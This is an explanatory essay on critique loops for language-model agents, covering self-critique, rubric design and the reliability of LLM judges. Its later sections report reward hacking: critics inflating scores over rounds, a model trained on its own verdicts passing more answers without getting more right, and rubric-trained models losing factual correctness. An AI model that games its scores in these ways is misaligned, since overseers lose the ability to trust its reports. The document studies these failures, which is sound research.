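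GPT-4 was a poor critic of its own work mainly because it rejected correct answers, not because it was lenient. In a separate test of its verdicts, it rejected 113 of 118 correct graph colourings and 100 of 103 correct Mystery Blocksworld plans. In graph colouring, it often cited links that did not exist. A loop with such a critic discards correct answers and ends with a later, worse one. A model that checks its own work badly may therefore be too strict or too lenient, and instructions to be more sceptical would have made these results even worse.

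Stechly and colleagues also argue that the content of the feedback hardly matters as long as the verdict is right. Their graph colouring results support this, but their Blocksworld results don't. In Blocksworld, GPT-4 solved 60% of the problems when told only that its plan was wrong, and 87% when the program also identified the first error.

Self-critique does improve planning in newer models. Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, repeated the Blocksworld test with models from 2024. Gemini 1.5 Pro improved from 49.8% to 85.5% when it criticised its own plans, and to 89.3% with a majority vote of five critiques. It reached 91.5% with an exact checker in the same loop, so self-critique provided most of the gain that an exact checker did. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 68% to 89.5%. On Mystery Blocksworld, Gemini improved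 from 22.3% to 35.2% with self-critique, but reached only 37.3% with an exact checker, so most of the remaining failures came from the actor.

Part of this improvement must come from better prompts, because the critic received the rules of the puzzle, a checking procedure and worked examples. The typical error also changed: Gemini rarely rejected a correct plan and mostly erred by passing incorrect ones. The smaller Gemma 2 27B gained nothing on Blocksworld, and the study did not include graph colouring or the Game of 24. These models are two years old, so current ones may well do better. According to *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), training even small models to judge their own solutions made them much more accurate at it, and the skill carried over to another model's solutions.

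An exact checker is the better choice for anything it covers, but it should not come from the actor. *Reflexion*'s agent wrote its own tests, so a misunderstanding of the task can appear in both the program and the test.

### A critic that inspects the environment

Many agents work on tasks that have no exact checker, but a critic can still look up the facts. Li and colleagues tested a critic that does this. The harness pauses the agent and restores a copy of its environment as it was at that step. The critic, which runs on the same model as the agent, reads the record so far and uses the agent's tools to examine the copy, with instructions to change nothing. It then checks whether the agent has met the requirements and whether the agent's claims are true. If it finds a problem, it sends the agent a critique and a corrected next step.

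This critic can see the actor's reasoning and has the same preferences, so two of the causes of leniency still apply. But it can obtain facts the actor lacked. For instance, if the actor concludes that it has sent a payment, the critic can check whether the payment appears in the app.

The researchers compared four ways of intervening on AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate simulated apps, and on benchmarks for household tasks and online shopping. A separate monitor, trained on the results of earlier interventions, chose when to intervene, either during the run or by rolling back a finished one. With Gemma, the inspecting critic raised scores by an average of 3.3 points across these six settings, compared with 2.4 points for plain reflection, in which the model reviews its progress without looking anything up. The critic did better than reflection in four of the six settings, but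 it also supplied the next step as code, which reflection did not, so inspection may not account for the whole difference.

Advice from a stronger model added 3.4 points, about as much as the critic. The best method, which added 6.5 points, had the agent's own model write guidance from a note on the agent's typical failures in earlier tasks. Knowing the typical failures therefore helped more than seeing the current state, and a developer could give a critic both kinds of information.

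Each critique by inspection used about 6,300 tokens when the agent was Gemma, compared with 2,300 for a reflection. When the agent was Qwen3.6-35B, it used 20,100, compared with 4,300. But most of the tokens in an intervention went to the steps the agent took afterwards, and the critic accounted for 11% of them with Gemma and 19% with Qwen.

Interrupting a run that was going well did more damage. On AppWorld, intervening at a random step of a successful run lowered the average score with every method, by up to 14 points for Gemma and 32 for Qwen. The monitor therefore had a limit on the share of successful runs it could disturb. This gives a skill's author a reason to check at natural stopping points, such as before a payment or at the end of a draft, rather than after every action.

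### A person

A person can notice that a brief answers the wrong question or that a game is no fun, even when no criterion covers the problem. People also share fewer of a model's errors. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLM-Evaluators (aka LLM-as-Judge)*, a review of about two dozen papers, describes a study of summaries in which individual experts' ratings correlated with the experts' average at 0.8 to 0.9. The ratings of GPT-3.5, now a very old model, correlated with the experts' at only 0.3 to 0.6.

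According to the same review, model critics can be orders of magnitude faster and cheaper than human annotators. In a loop, speed may matter more than cost, because the actor has to wait for a verdict in every round. It usually makes sense to have programs and models check the output in each round and to ask a person for one decision at the end, or before an irreversible action. Like a model critic, the person needs access to the evidence as well as the agent's final message.

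### When the cheap check is enough

The easiest setup is for the actor to check its own draft in the same conversation. This is good enough when the draft contains everything the check needs and the model can apply the criterion without specialist knowledge or taste. "Every section on this list is present" meets these conditions, but "the design is original" does not. The small ratios on IFEval suggest that self-preference does little harm to checks that meet them.

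The wording of the list matters a lot. Bohnet and colleagues removed parts of the critique prompt one after another on a larger set of Blocksworld problems, about 56% of which Gemini solved on the first attempt.

| What the critique prompt contained | Solved after ten rounds |
|---|---|
| Rules of the puzzle, a three-step check and an order to verify every action | 79.5% |
| The same without the rules | 74.4% |
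| Only the order to verify every action | 64.0% |
| A general request to verify the plan | 57.5% |

In the three-step check, the model had to look up an action's preconditions, decide whether the plan had met them, and write down the resulting state. With these full instructions, the same model gained 24 points without outside help, compared with almost nothing when it was given only a general request to verify. The critique ran as a separate prompt containing only the problem and the plan, so the experiment is more direct evidence for using a precise list than for keeping the critique in the same conversation.

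To decide whether to add a separate critic, a developer can adapt the earlier break-even calculation and count only the extra faults it catches and its extra cost. With $p$ still the share of good drafts, $L$ the cost of a fault that gets through, $d$ the share of faulty drafts that each critic leads the actor to fix, and $c$ the cost of each check, the separate critic pays when

$$(1-p)\,(d_{\text{separate}} - d_{\text{self}})\,L > c_{\text{separate}} - c_{\text{self}}$$

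Suppose 90% of drafts are good, an unfixed fault costs $20, a self-check fixes half of the faulty drafts, and a separate critic fixes 70%. The separate critic then saves 40 cents more per draft than the self-check, so it isn't worth using if it costs $1 more per draft. If a fault costs $200, the critic saves $4 more per draft, which is well above the extra $1.

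## How explicit must a criterion be?

Anthropic's guide to Outcomes contrasts two criteria for a CSV file, which is a table stored as plain text: "The data looks good" and "The CSV contains a price column with numeric values". An author could be more explicit still:

> Open prices.csv. Every row must have a number greater than zero in the column "price". Report how many rows you checked and copy out any row that fails.

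The table gives the verdicts that a competent critic could defend under each wording.

| Fault in the file | "The data looks good" | "A price column with numeric values" | The longer version |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has no price column | Fail, or pass if the critic doesn't expect prices | Fail | Fail |
| Twelve of its 1,000 prices read "n/a" | Pass or fail | Pass or fail | Fail |
| Every price is a year out of date | Pass or fail | Pass | Pass |

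The criterion "The data looks good" leaves the verdict to the critic's opinion, and Anthropic warns that vague criteria produce noisy evaluations. A criterion that names the price column settles what to do if that column is missing, but critics could still disagree about whether twelve gaps in it matter. A longer criterion that also covers gaps settles this, though its author could just as well turn it into a script. The two more explicit criteria make the verdict easier to predict, but neither mentions dates, so a critic that noticed the prices were old could reject the file only under "The data looks good."

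A careful rubric can still contain vague words. Anthropic's sample rubric for valuing a company calls for growth assumptions that are "explicitly stated and reasonable". Two critics will agree on whether the spreadsheet states the assumptions, but they may disagree on whether the assumptions are reasonable. For growth after the forecast period, the rubric instead caps the rate at the long-term growth rate of the economy.

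### What the actor gains from a written standard

An explicit criterion can help the actor as well as the critic. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) measured how much it helps on 1,000 difficult problems from 11 fields. The problems came from the California bar exam, South Korean university essay exams, a collection of mathematics and statistics questions, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions on many subjects.

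Each problem has a checklist of yes-or-no questions, with 9.9 items on average and 23 at most. Some checklists came with the exam. For most problems, language models drafted the checklist from the problem and a reference answer, and the researchers then revised it. They also had GPT-4.1 check the reference answers against the checklists and dropped the 1.1% of items those answers failed. Six experts with doctorates reviewed 854 of the items and judged 96.1% appropriate.

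Lee and colleagues had 34 models answer the problems and revise their answers over five rounds. GPT-4.1 checked every version and passed it only if it met every item on the list. In one condition, the models received no feedback and decided when to stop revising. In the other, which the researchers call guided refinement, they received the items their last answer had failed. The table gives the percentage of problems on which a model's answer passed.

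| Model | First answer | No feedback, round 5 | Guided, round 2 | Guided, round 3 | Guided, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 76.4 | 87.9 | 94.7 |
| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 29.1 | 64.8 | 73.9 | 79.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.4 | 21.8 | 76.9 | 89.2 | 95.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 | 81.7 | 94.3 | 98.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1 | 7.9 | 57.6 | 77.7 | 91.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.7 | 4.6 | 43.2 | 59.2 | 69.7 |
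| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4 | 1.0 | 15.9 | 21.2 | 30.1 |

No model's score changed by more than 2.6 points without feedback, but several models that had passed on fewer than a quarter of the problems passed on more than 95% with guidance. The starting scores are low partly because an answer fails if it misses a single item. GPT-4.1's first answers met 68% of the items on average, so a typical draft needed several specific repairs rather than a complete rewrite.

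Guided feedback states the standard and identifies where the actor's draft falls short. To separate the effects of these two kinds of information, Lee and colleagues gave two models the whole checklist after their first answer, without telling them which items they had failed.

| Model and round | No checklist | Whole checklist | Failed items only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, round 2 | 30.7 | 70.7 | 76.4 |
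| Gemini 2.5 Pro, round 5 | 31.3 | 75.8 | 94.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, round 2 | 4.8 | 45.0 | 43.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, round 5 | 4.6 | 48.2 | 69.7 |

If $U$, $K$ and $G$ are the scores in the three columns, the total benefit of guidance is

$$G - U = \underbrace{(K-U)}_{\text{knowing the standard}} + \underbrace{(G-K)}_{\text{knowing where the draft falls short}}$$

In round 5, Gemini's total benefit was 63.4, with 44.5 from knowing the standard and 18.9 from the verdicts. Llama's was 65.1, with 43.6 from the standard and 21.5 from the verdicts. Knowing the standard therefore accounted for about two-thirds of the benefit with both models. In round 2 it accounted for nearly all of the benefit, and Llama did slightly better when given the whole list than when given only the items it had failed. The verdicts mattered more in later rounds. Models that had only the list improved little after round 2,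 presumably because they couldn't tell which items they were still failing, while models that received verdicts kept finding things to fix.

This supports putting the criteria in the actor's prompt from the start and using the critic for whatever the actor still misses. But a checklist drawn from a reference answer may give away part of the answer. For example, an item requiring an essay to identify a particular legal defence reveals which defence to discuss. A house style guide reveals much less about what to write, so putting one in the prompt may help less. GPT-4.1 supplied both the feedback and the final score, so some of the later gains may come from fitting the outputs to that particular critic.

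In a further test, models received feedback on only half of the items. They fixed those items but still struggled with the rest, so an author can't expect the actor to work out missing criteria from the ones it has.

### How accurately critics apply explicit criteria

Current models are very accurate when the criterion is simple and they are given the evidence. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) gave ten models 600 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, each with the correct answer and an answer from Gemini 3.1 Pro, and asked them whether Gemini's answer was right. Across 60 combinations of model, instructions and reasoning effort, accuracy averaged 96.5%, and the lowest was 92.7%. These figures may be a little too high. When at least 90% of the combinations agreed, the researchers treated the majority verdict as the truth, so an error shared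 by nearly all the combinations would count as correct.

Accuracy is lower when the critic has to decide whether free text makes a point. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) presents open-source software for grading with rubrics and tests it on students' answers to four chemistry exam questions, which people had already graded against 27 yes-or-no criteria. Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the human graders on 78.0% of 819 verdicts. Each question had six to eight criteria. If errors were independent, a critic with this accuracy would get every verdict right on only $0.78^7$, or about 18%, of answers graded against seven criteria.

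Earlier researchers had trained RoBERTa, a much smaller and older model, on human-graded answers, and it reached 86.8% on the same task. RoBERTa probably learned how strictly the graders applied each criterion, which Gemini couldn't infer from the wording alone.

Rao and Callison-Burch also had two models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, check research reports against 931 criteria that AI researchers had written. The two critics gave the same verdict 78.5% of the time. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

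$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance, given each critic's rate of yes verdicts. Kappa was 0.53, which implies chance agreement of about 54%, so the critics achieved roughly half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

Evaluators disagreed on 27.9% of the criteria that called for critical analysis, but on only 14% to 15% of those about enumeration or depth. A developer can find the vague criteria in a rubric the same way, by running two critics on the same drafts, and then rewrite the ones on which the critics disagree most.

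### When detailed instructions help

Studies disagree about how much a critic gains from detailed criteria. In *Evaluating the Evaluator*, Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues had models score texts on 34 qualities, such as fluency, factuality and surprise, and measured how closely the scores correlated with people's. One prompt asked only for a score for quality, another named the criterion, and the most detailed also defined it and described every score. GPT-4 Turbo's scores under these prompts had correlations of 0.414, 0.468 and 0.469 respectively, so naming the criterion provided almost all of the gain.

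Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, concluded that criteria are crucial. They used BIGGEN-Bench, a benchmark where each task has its own human-written criteria. When they removed the criteria from the prompt, GPT-4o's correlation with human scores fell from 0.666 to 0.591 and Llama 3.1 70B's from 0.641 to 0.555.

These studies used different baselines. The tiny gain for GPT-4 Turbo came from replacing the criterion's name with a full rubric, whereas Yamauchi and colleagues compared full criteria with none. Their critics also had a reference answer in that comparison, which conveys part of the standard, while the critics in the other study never had one. A fairer comparison uses the results without reference answers and measures the gain over no criteria in both studies.

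| Study | Critic | No criteria | Full criteria | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murugadoss and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.414 | 0.469 | 0.055 |
| Murugadoss and colleagues | Llama 3 70B | 0.299 | 0.367 | 0.068 |
| Yamauchi and colleagues | GPT-4o | 0.487 | 0.638 | 0.151 |
| Yamauchi and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.346 | 0.581 | 0.235 |

The gains in BIGGEN-Bench are still about three times as large. The critics were slightly different models, but the tasks probably explain most of the gap. A model can judge whether text is "fluent" fairly well without a definition, but it can't tell what the author of one particular task wanted unless the criteria say so.

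Murugadoss and colleagues' results on individual datasets fit this explanation. With the full rubric, the average correlation across their critics rose from 0.345 to 0.376 for news summaries, but from 0.193 to 0.340 for a set of creative stories with less common criteria. So a skill's author should describe the organisation's own conventions and leave out explanations of good grammar.

More detailed criteria can't make up for a critic's lack of ability. GPT-4's scores for the logical correctness of solutions had a correlation of 0.68 with people's, compared with 0.34 for Llama 3 70B's. The models other than GPT-4 mostly gave wrong solutions high marks. Another study, *Judging the Judges* (2024), found that only the strongest critics benefited from longer guidelines. Weaker models agreed less with people when given these, and the paper suggests this was because they couldn't follow so many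 instructions at once.

For the newer critics that Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested, the amount of detail in the prompt hardly affected accuracy but changed the kind of error. With a minimal prompt, 81.3% of errors were false passes. With a long prompt that included a step-by-step procedure and several examples, the share fell to 52.4%, and nine of the ten models became stricter. A critic with the study's average accuracy would make 21 errors in 600 verdicts. Switching from the minimal prompt to the long one would reduce its false passes from about 17 to 11 and increase its false fails from about 4 to 10.

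Vaugrante and Hagendorff recommend minimal prompts because extra detail barely improves accuracy. That advice suits a researcher who wants an average score, but a critique loop may benefit from the stricter critic. Anthropic points out that a critic that is too strict adds an extra round, while one that is too lenient ends the loop with the bad version in place. But the extra round does little harm only if the actor doesn't spoil a good draft while revising it.

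Changing the model affected strictness more than changing the instructions. On 124 answers where nearly all the critics agreed, every error by GPT-5.5 was a false fail and every error by Gemini 3.7 Flash was a false pass. The answers under review came from another Gemini model, so self-preference may have contributed. In any case, an author who has adjusted a rubric to suit one critic should retest it before switching critics.

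### Yes-or-no items and scales

A loop can use the answer to a yes-or-no criterion directly to decide whether to stop. Rao and Callison-Burch compared yes-or-no criteria with other forms on 100 artificial chatbot conversations. Gemini 3 Flash matched the reference label on factual accuracy, a yes-or-no item, 87% of the time. On four qualities with graded scales, such as helpfulness and naturalness, it gave the exact right score only 38% to 58% of the time, but was within one step 85% to 93% of the time.

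This doesn't prove that yes-or-no items are more reliable, because a critic that guesses is more likely to be right when it has only two options. The test also contained just one yes-or-no item, and Rao and Callison-Burch warn against drawing a general ranking from it. In a loop, a critic's error matters if it moves the score across the passing threshold. If a draft needs 4 out of 5 to pass, scoring a 3 as a 4 produces a false pass, but scoring a 2 as a 1 doesn't change the result.

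Yamauchi and colleagues found that describing only scores 1 and 5 worked about as well as describing all five scores, but they measured agreement over the whole scale. A loop with a threshold of 4 depends on distinguishing a 3 from a 4, so its author should keep the descriptions of those two scores unless a test shows that they make no difference.

Even the numbers on a scale can affect the ratings. Vaugrante and Hagendorff had models rate the toxicity of sentences on four scales, then converted the results to a range of 1 to 7. On a scale from −3 to 3, models rated sentences 0.31 points too toxic on average, probably because they treated zero as "neutral" rather than as the middle of the range. The error shrank when the prompt described what the scores meant.

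Some drafts don't contain enough information to judge a criterion, so Autorubric lets a critic mark it as impossible to assess. The developer chooses whether to skip that criterion, give it partial credit or count it as a failure. Skipping is risky in a critique loop because a draft could pass with a claim that the critic couldn't check.

### One criterion at a time

When a critic judges several qualities together, its judgment of one can affect its judgment of the others. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) describes evidence that models often confuse separate qualities, such as fluency and relevance, and interpret a criterion differently from how the prompt defines it.

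This kind of mistake is hard to detect by repeating the check, because a critic can apply its own standard very consistently. In the BIGGEN-Bench experiment, GPT-4o's scores matched people's scores less well without the criteria, but they were just as consistent over five attempts (0.909 without the criteria and 0.908 with them, where 1 is perfect agreement).

Autorubric sends each criterion to the model in a separate call, so the model evaluates only one criterion at a time. This costs more because the model has to process the draft again for every criterion, although providers often charge less for recently processed text.

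Separate calls don't help if each one still covers too much. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) describes critics in an educational product that had to check every instruction in a conversation, including long system messages. It recommends deciding in advance which instructions matter most and building a specific critic for each. Calibrating the critics in the same project reduced the number of test cases with a complaint about output quality from 459 to 50. A drop this large suggests that most of the original complaints were false alarms, but it's impossible to tell from the count alone whether the calibrated critics also began to miss real faults.

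### Examples and evidence

An example with a correct verdict can show a critic how to judge borderline cases when a definition can't. In the chemistry test, adding five graded answers raised agreement with the human graders from 78.0% to 80.7%. The examples corrected 54 verdicts but made 32 others wrong. Autorubric balances passing and failing examples because a critic that sees mostly passes might learn to expect them.

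Examples may also matter more than long definitions. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) tested instructions for models that look for errors in translations. A detailed set of instructions with its examples removed worked less well than a much shorter set. The researchers suggest that detailed definitions on their own restrict the model too much.

A criterion can also specify what the grader must find before it passes a draft. If the rubric for the fast-charging brief had read only "check that the brief covers demand charges", the grader could have passed the draft for having a paragraph on the subject. According to Anthropic, most first drafts pass under wording like this, and the loop never runs. The actual rubric required a figure, so the grader had to look for a specific fact. Anthropic also advises describing the proof wanted instead of the command that would produce it, because if the command isn't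 available, the check may be silently skipped.

Asking the critic to explain its thinking, which is different from asking for evidence, doesn't make its verdict much more accurate once the criteria are clear. With criteria and a reference answer in the prompt, GPT-4o's correlation with human scores was 0.666 when it reasoned before scoring and 0.664 when it didn't. With neither in the prompt, reasoning raised the correlation from 0.422 to 0.487. A loop still needs the explanation, because the actor uses it to revise.

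A critic also needs the right evidence. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports that when critics received a plausible but wrong source, their false accusations rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer, and they didn't find more real errors. It recommends giving a critic either the material the system used or none. A skill that gives its critic an outdated style guide may therefore get worse results than one that provides no style guide.

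### Writing down taste

Anthropic's experiment with web pages tested whether criteria can work for something as subjective as design. The engineer thought that "Is this design beautiful?" was too hard to answer consistently, so they wrote criteria based on their own design principles:

- *Design quality* means that colours, type, layout and images combine into a coherent whole with a distinct mood.
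- *Originality* means that a human designer would recognise deliberate choices. Unmodified stock components fail, as do typical signs of AI design such as purple gradients over white cards.
- *Craft* covers technical basics such as spacing and contrast.
- *Functionality* means that users can find the main actions and complete tasks without guessing.

Claude already did well on craft and functionality, so the engineer gave more weight to design quality and originality. They also gave the critic examples with detailed scores, to bring its judgement closer to their own and to keep its standards from drifting between rounds. The loop ran for 5 to 15 rounds per page, and a full run could take four hours. The critic operated each page in a browser before scoring it. After each verdict, the actor chose whether to refine its design or try a completely different style.

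These criteria vary a lot in how explicit they are. Almost anyone could spot a purple gradient over a white card, but "a coherent whole" requires much more judgment from the critic. The graded examples were probably most useful for vague criteria like this. Scores generally rose over the rounds and then levelled off, but they can't have fully captured the engineer's taste, because the engineer preferred some of the middle versions.

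Phrases in the criteria such as "the best designs are museum quality" also pushed the pages towards one particular look, which the engineer hadn't expected. "Museum quality" is a vague test, and two critics could easily disagree about whether a page meets it. But the actor read the criteria too, and the phrase seems to have suggested a style to it. An author who wants varied designs should therefore check what a phrase makes the actor produce, as well as how the critic interprets it.

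One engineer's preferences can't show what other people would have thought of the pages, but the toxicity study gives some idea of how much disagreement limits a critic. People agreed less about toxicity than about whether a sentence was positive or negative (0.68 compared with 0.86, where 1 is perfect). Detailed instructions raised the models' agreement with the average human toxicity rating from 0.910 to 0.941 on the same measure, but made no real difference to the positive-or-negative task, where agreement was already 0.96. When people disagree, an average may not represent anyone's view, so whoever writes a criterion about taste has to decide whose taste it should follow.

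A criterion can also be explicit and still measure the wrong thing. One of the rubrics Murugadoss and colleagues used scores stories for "logicality", which it defines as obeying common sense. It describes all five scores, from a story "full of absurd things" at 1 to one that fully makes sense at 5. By that standard, *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* should get a 1. Describing the five scores more precisely would only make critics agree more closely on that score.

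## What happens to qualities the criteria leave out?

If no criterion covers a quality, the critic won't check it, so any fault in that quality in the first draft will probably remain in the last. Revision can also introduce new faults, because the actor may sacrifice an unlisted quality to satisfy the criteria.

Both happened on a small scale in the brief on fast charging. The actor's instructions called for one page, but the rubric had no criterion for length. According to Anthropic's log, the first draft had 7,607 characters, roughly two pages even without the list of sources, and the grader didn't object. The actor then made the two additions the grader had asked for, and the second draft had 7,989 characters. An extra 5% matters little, but the rubric wouldn't have limited the brief's growth if the grader had asked for ten additions.

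These problems need different remedies. A new criterion or one careful reading by a person can deal with a fault that was in the draft from the start. Damage from revision also depends on how many rounds the loop runs and how much of the draft the actor may change.

### Twelve units of effort

Suppose an actor has twelve units of effort to divide among four qualities of a report: accuracy, coverage, formatting and clarity. Each quality is worth the square root of the units spent on it, so the first unit does more good than the fourth. The rubric lists the first three qualities and omits clarity. If the actor spends $x$ units on clarity and divides the rest equally, the rubric score $S$ and the true value $V$ are

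$$S = 3\sqrt{\frac{12-x}{3}}, \qquad V = S + \sqrt{x}$$

| Units spent on clarity | Rubric score | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.24 | 6.69 |
| 3 | 5.20 | 6.93 |
| 2 | 5.48 | 6.89 |
| 1 | 5.74 | 6.74 |
| 0 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

Spending three units of effort on each quality produces the best report, with a true value of 6.93 and a score of 5.20. Moving all the effort to the listed qualities raises the score by 15%, to 6.00, but lowers the true value by 13%, also to 6.00. A developer who saw only the score would report an improvement.

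Most of the loss comes at the end. Taking the first unit away from clarity lowers the true value by 0.04, while taking the last lowers it by 0.74. If the first draft had six units on clarity, revision would raise both the score and the true value until the split was even. So the two may rise together at first but not continue to do so.

The example also assumes that the total effort is fixed. If another round gave the actor three more units for the listed qualities and left clarity alone, the score would rise from 5.20 to 6.00 and the true value from 6.93 to 7.73. Revision harms clarity only if the qualities compete for a limited resource. Computation often isn't limited, because the harness can run another round. But space on the page and the reader's attention are limited, and every added figure or caveat uses some of both.

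### When an incomplete objective does harm

Economists studied this problem in employment contracts long before language models. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) models a worker who divides effort among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. If working more on one task makes it harder for the worker to work on the others, a bonus for a measured task draws effort away from the rest. The employer may then do better to pay a fixed wage, provided the worker does a reasonable job without a bonus. The paper gives the example of paying teachers according to test scores, which could lead them to neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

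The comparison with a paid worker applies only to how an actor divides its effort, since an actor earns no wage. But like the worker, a language model does a good deal of work that nobody has listed. For example, its first drafts are usually readable even when no criterion mentions readability, and a loop that rewards only other qualities may make later drafts less readable.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out when optimising an incomplete objective leaves people worse off. In its model, a person values $L$ attributes of the world, and limited resources prevent all of them from rising at once. The system receives a *proxy*, an objective that includes only some of these attributes.

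Their first theorem is that if the system settles on a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the system could improve its score by lowering it a little and using the freed resources to raise a listed attribute. The effort example ends this way, with no effort going to clarity. It has the same form as one of their examples, in which a content recommendation system optimises two of the four things its designers care about.

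The loss in the effort example is limited because clarity can't fall below zero. A second theorem gives two conditions under which true utility eventually falls below any given level. The first is that any sufficiently large change must be either impossible or undesirable. This holds, for example, if an attribute's benefit relative to the resources it requires shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows. The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough to do serious damage.

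The model also explains why optimisation can help at first. Let $U$ be the true utility, $C$ the use of resources and $s_i$ the level of attribute $i$. The *sensitivity* of an attribute is

$$\frac{\partial U / \partial s_i}{\partial C / \partial s_i}$$

or roughly how much utility one more unit of resources would add there. Near the starting point, a higher score means higher utility if the proxy covers the attributes with the highest sensitivities and the system wastes nothing. In the effort example with six units on clarity, the sensitivity is 0.35 for each listed quality and 0.20 for clarity, so moving effort to the listed ones helps. At the even split all four are 0.29, and moving more effort does harm.

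A loop of three rounds meets some of the conditions for a loss:

| Condition | Does a three-round loop meet it? |
|---|---|
| The criteria omit something of value | Almost always |
| Improving a listed quality uses something the omitted ones need | Often, as when an addition makes a report longer, but not when the actor corrects a wrong date |
| The system pushes its score as high as it can | No, because the loop stops at a pass or after three rounds |
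| An omitted quality can fall far enough to do serious damage | Rarely for style, but possibly for a medical dose or a payment |

The theorems about losses describe what happens when optimisation continues indefinitely. A yes-or-no criterion stops rewarding changes once the draft meets it, so the theorems don't predict that a loop using such criteria will ruin its output.

But the result about early improvement doesn't guarantee that three rounds are safe either. It covers only small changes, and an actor can rewrite a whole document in one round. It also assumes that the system sacrifices an omitted quality only to improve a listed one, whereas a language model can spoil a good paragraph for no benefit. Without that assumption, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the best protection against the worst case is to switch the system off immediately. Only experiments can show how much harm a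 few rounds do in practice.

### Ratings that rose without the quality

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) compared a model critic's ratings of essays with people's ratings as a critique loop revised the essays. They started with 23 college application essays written by people. One model, either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, played both critic and author. In each of five rounds, the critic scored the essay from 1 to 10 on grammar, depth, detail and style, gave an overall score and suggested improvements, and the author then rewrote the essay. The critic and the author could each see either one or three earlier rounds. Running every essay under all four combinations produced 92 series of essays per model.

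Pan and colleagues also hired 23 people with humanities backgrounds to score the essays with the same rubric. Three people rated each essay, and nobody saw two versions from the same series, so raters couldn't favor a version just for being the latest.

With GPT-3.5, the critic and human raters gave the original essays similar scores, but the critic rated the rewritten ones much higher than the humans did. In the last round, human ratings fell while the critic's stayed level. Grammar was the only quality on which both sets of ratings kept rising. On the other qualities, human ratings either stopped improving after the first round or fell in the last few. With GPT-4, the gap was smaller, and human ratings rose in the later rounds.

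The conversation history seems to have skewed the critic's scores. A copy of the critic that saw only one essay at a time gave GPT-3.5's essays scores close to people's. The gap between the critic's scores and people's also became statistically insignificant when the critic and the author saw different numbers of earlier rounds. This supports starting a new critic for each draft, as Outcomes does. Some of the change in scores was probably noise. In one published series, the critic's score for detail rose from 5 to 8 to 9, then fell to 7 for an essay identical to the previous one.

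This experiment shows that a critic can become a worse judge of the listed qualities as a loop continues. It isn't evidence about omitted qualities, because the people and the critic used the same rubric. Pan and colleagues also describe a study by Alexander Pan and others that is a better example of the second harm. In that study, a loop revised tweets to attract more engagement, and the tweets also became more toxic. Simulated people supplied the judgements, so the size of the effect on real readers is uncertain.

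Nobody seems to have repeated the essay experiment with current models. The closest later result is from *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), which trained Gemma-3-12B using its own verdicts on its answers to school mathematics problems. In three of five runs, the share of answers it passed rose from about 65% to between 81% and 86%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 24%. In the other two runs, the pass rate fell slightly. With a different checker, which solved each problem without seeing the model's answer, the pass rate stayed within one problem of the true accuracy, though the model didn't become reliably better at mathematics.

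### Training on rubric scores

Larger experiments on incomplete criteria come from rubric-based reinforcement learning. A model answers each question several times, a judge scores the answers against a rubric, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. This optimizes for the criteria far more heavily than a critique loop does. In one of the studies below, training used about 150,000 answers (600 steps of 256 each). The results can therefore show which qualities suffer when a model learns to meet a rubric, but not how much they would suffer in three rounds of critique.

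In some of these studies, quality rose with the score. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ARCO*, trained agents to answer questions that require several searches. A second model wrote three criteria for each step and scored the step against them, and it kept learning during training. If $s_t$ is its score for step $t$, and $R$ is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, it learned to reduce

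$$\Big(\sum_t s_t - R\Big)^2$$

so its scores for the steps had to add up to the actual result. Tian and colleagues measured success by whether the agent's answer exactly matched the right one. Compared with agents that had only learned from examples, accuracy rose by 4.2 to 9.0 percentage points across three benchmarks and two models. With a method that used a rubric written in advance and a judge that didn't learn, the gain was 0.6 to 3.4 points.

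The known answers probably explain much of this success. In one test, the full method gained 7.4 points, and a version that predicted scores without writing any criteria still gained 4.4. A loop that writes reports usually has no known answers to check its scores against.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that rubric scores and answer quality diverged when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions. Three stronger models compared its answers with those of the untrained model. These judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the medical questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

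These figures come from training with an accurate judge. With a weaker judge, the loss in overall quality was more than twice as large in medicine and five times as large in science. The more accurate judge reduced the loss, but the rubric it applied was still incomplete.

Mahmoud and colleagues found that the rubrics were consistently incomplete, with 90.2% of the weight on what an answer should contain and only 8.6% on whether it was correct or avoided something undesirable. During training, the share of content criteria the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of correctness and avoidance criteria it met slipped from 51.6% to 49.6%. This fits the idea that models lose qualities the rubric barely covers, but it is only a correlation. The researchers also ran each set-up only once, and all the judges were models.

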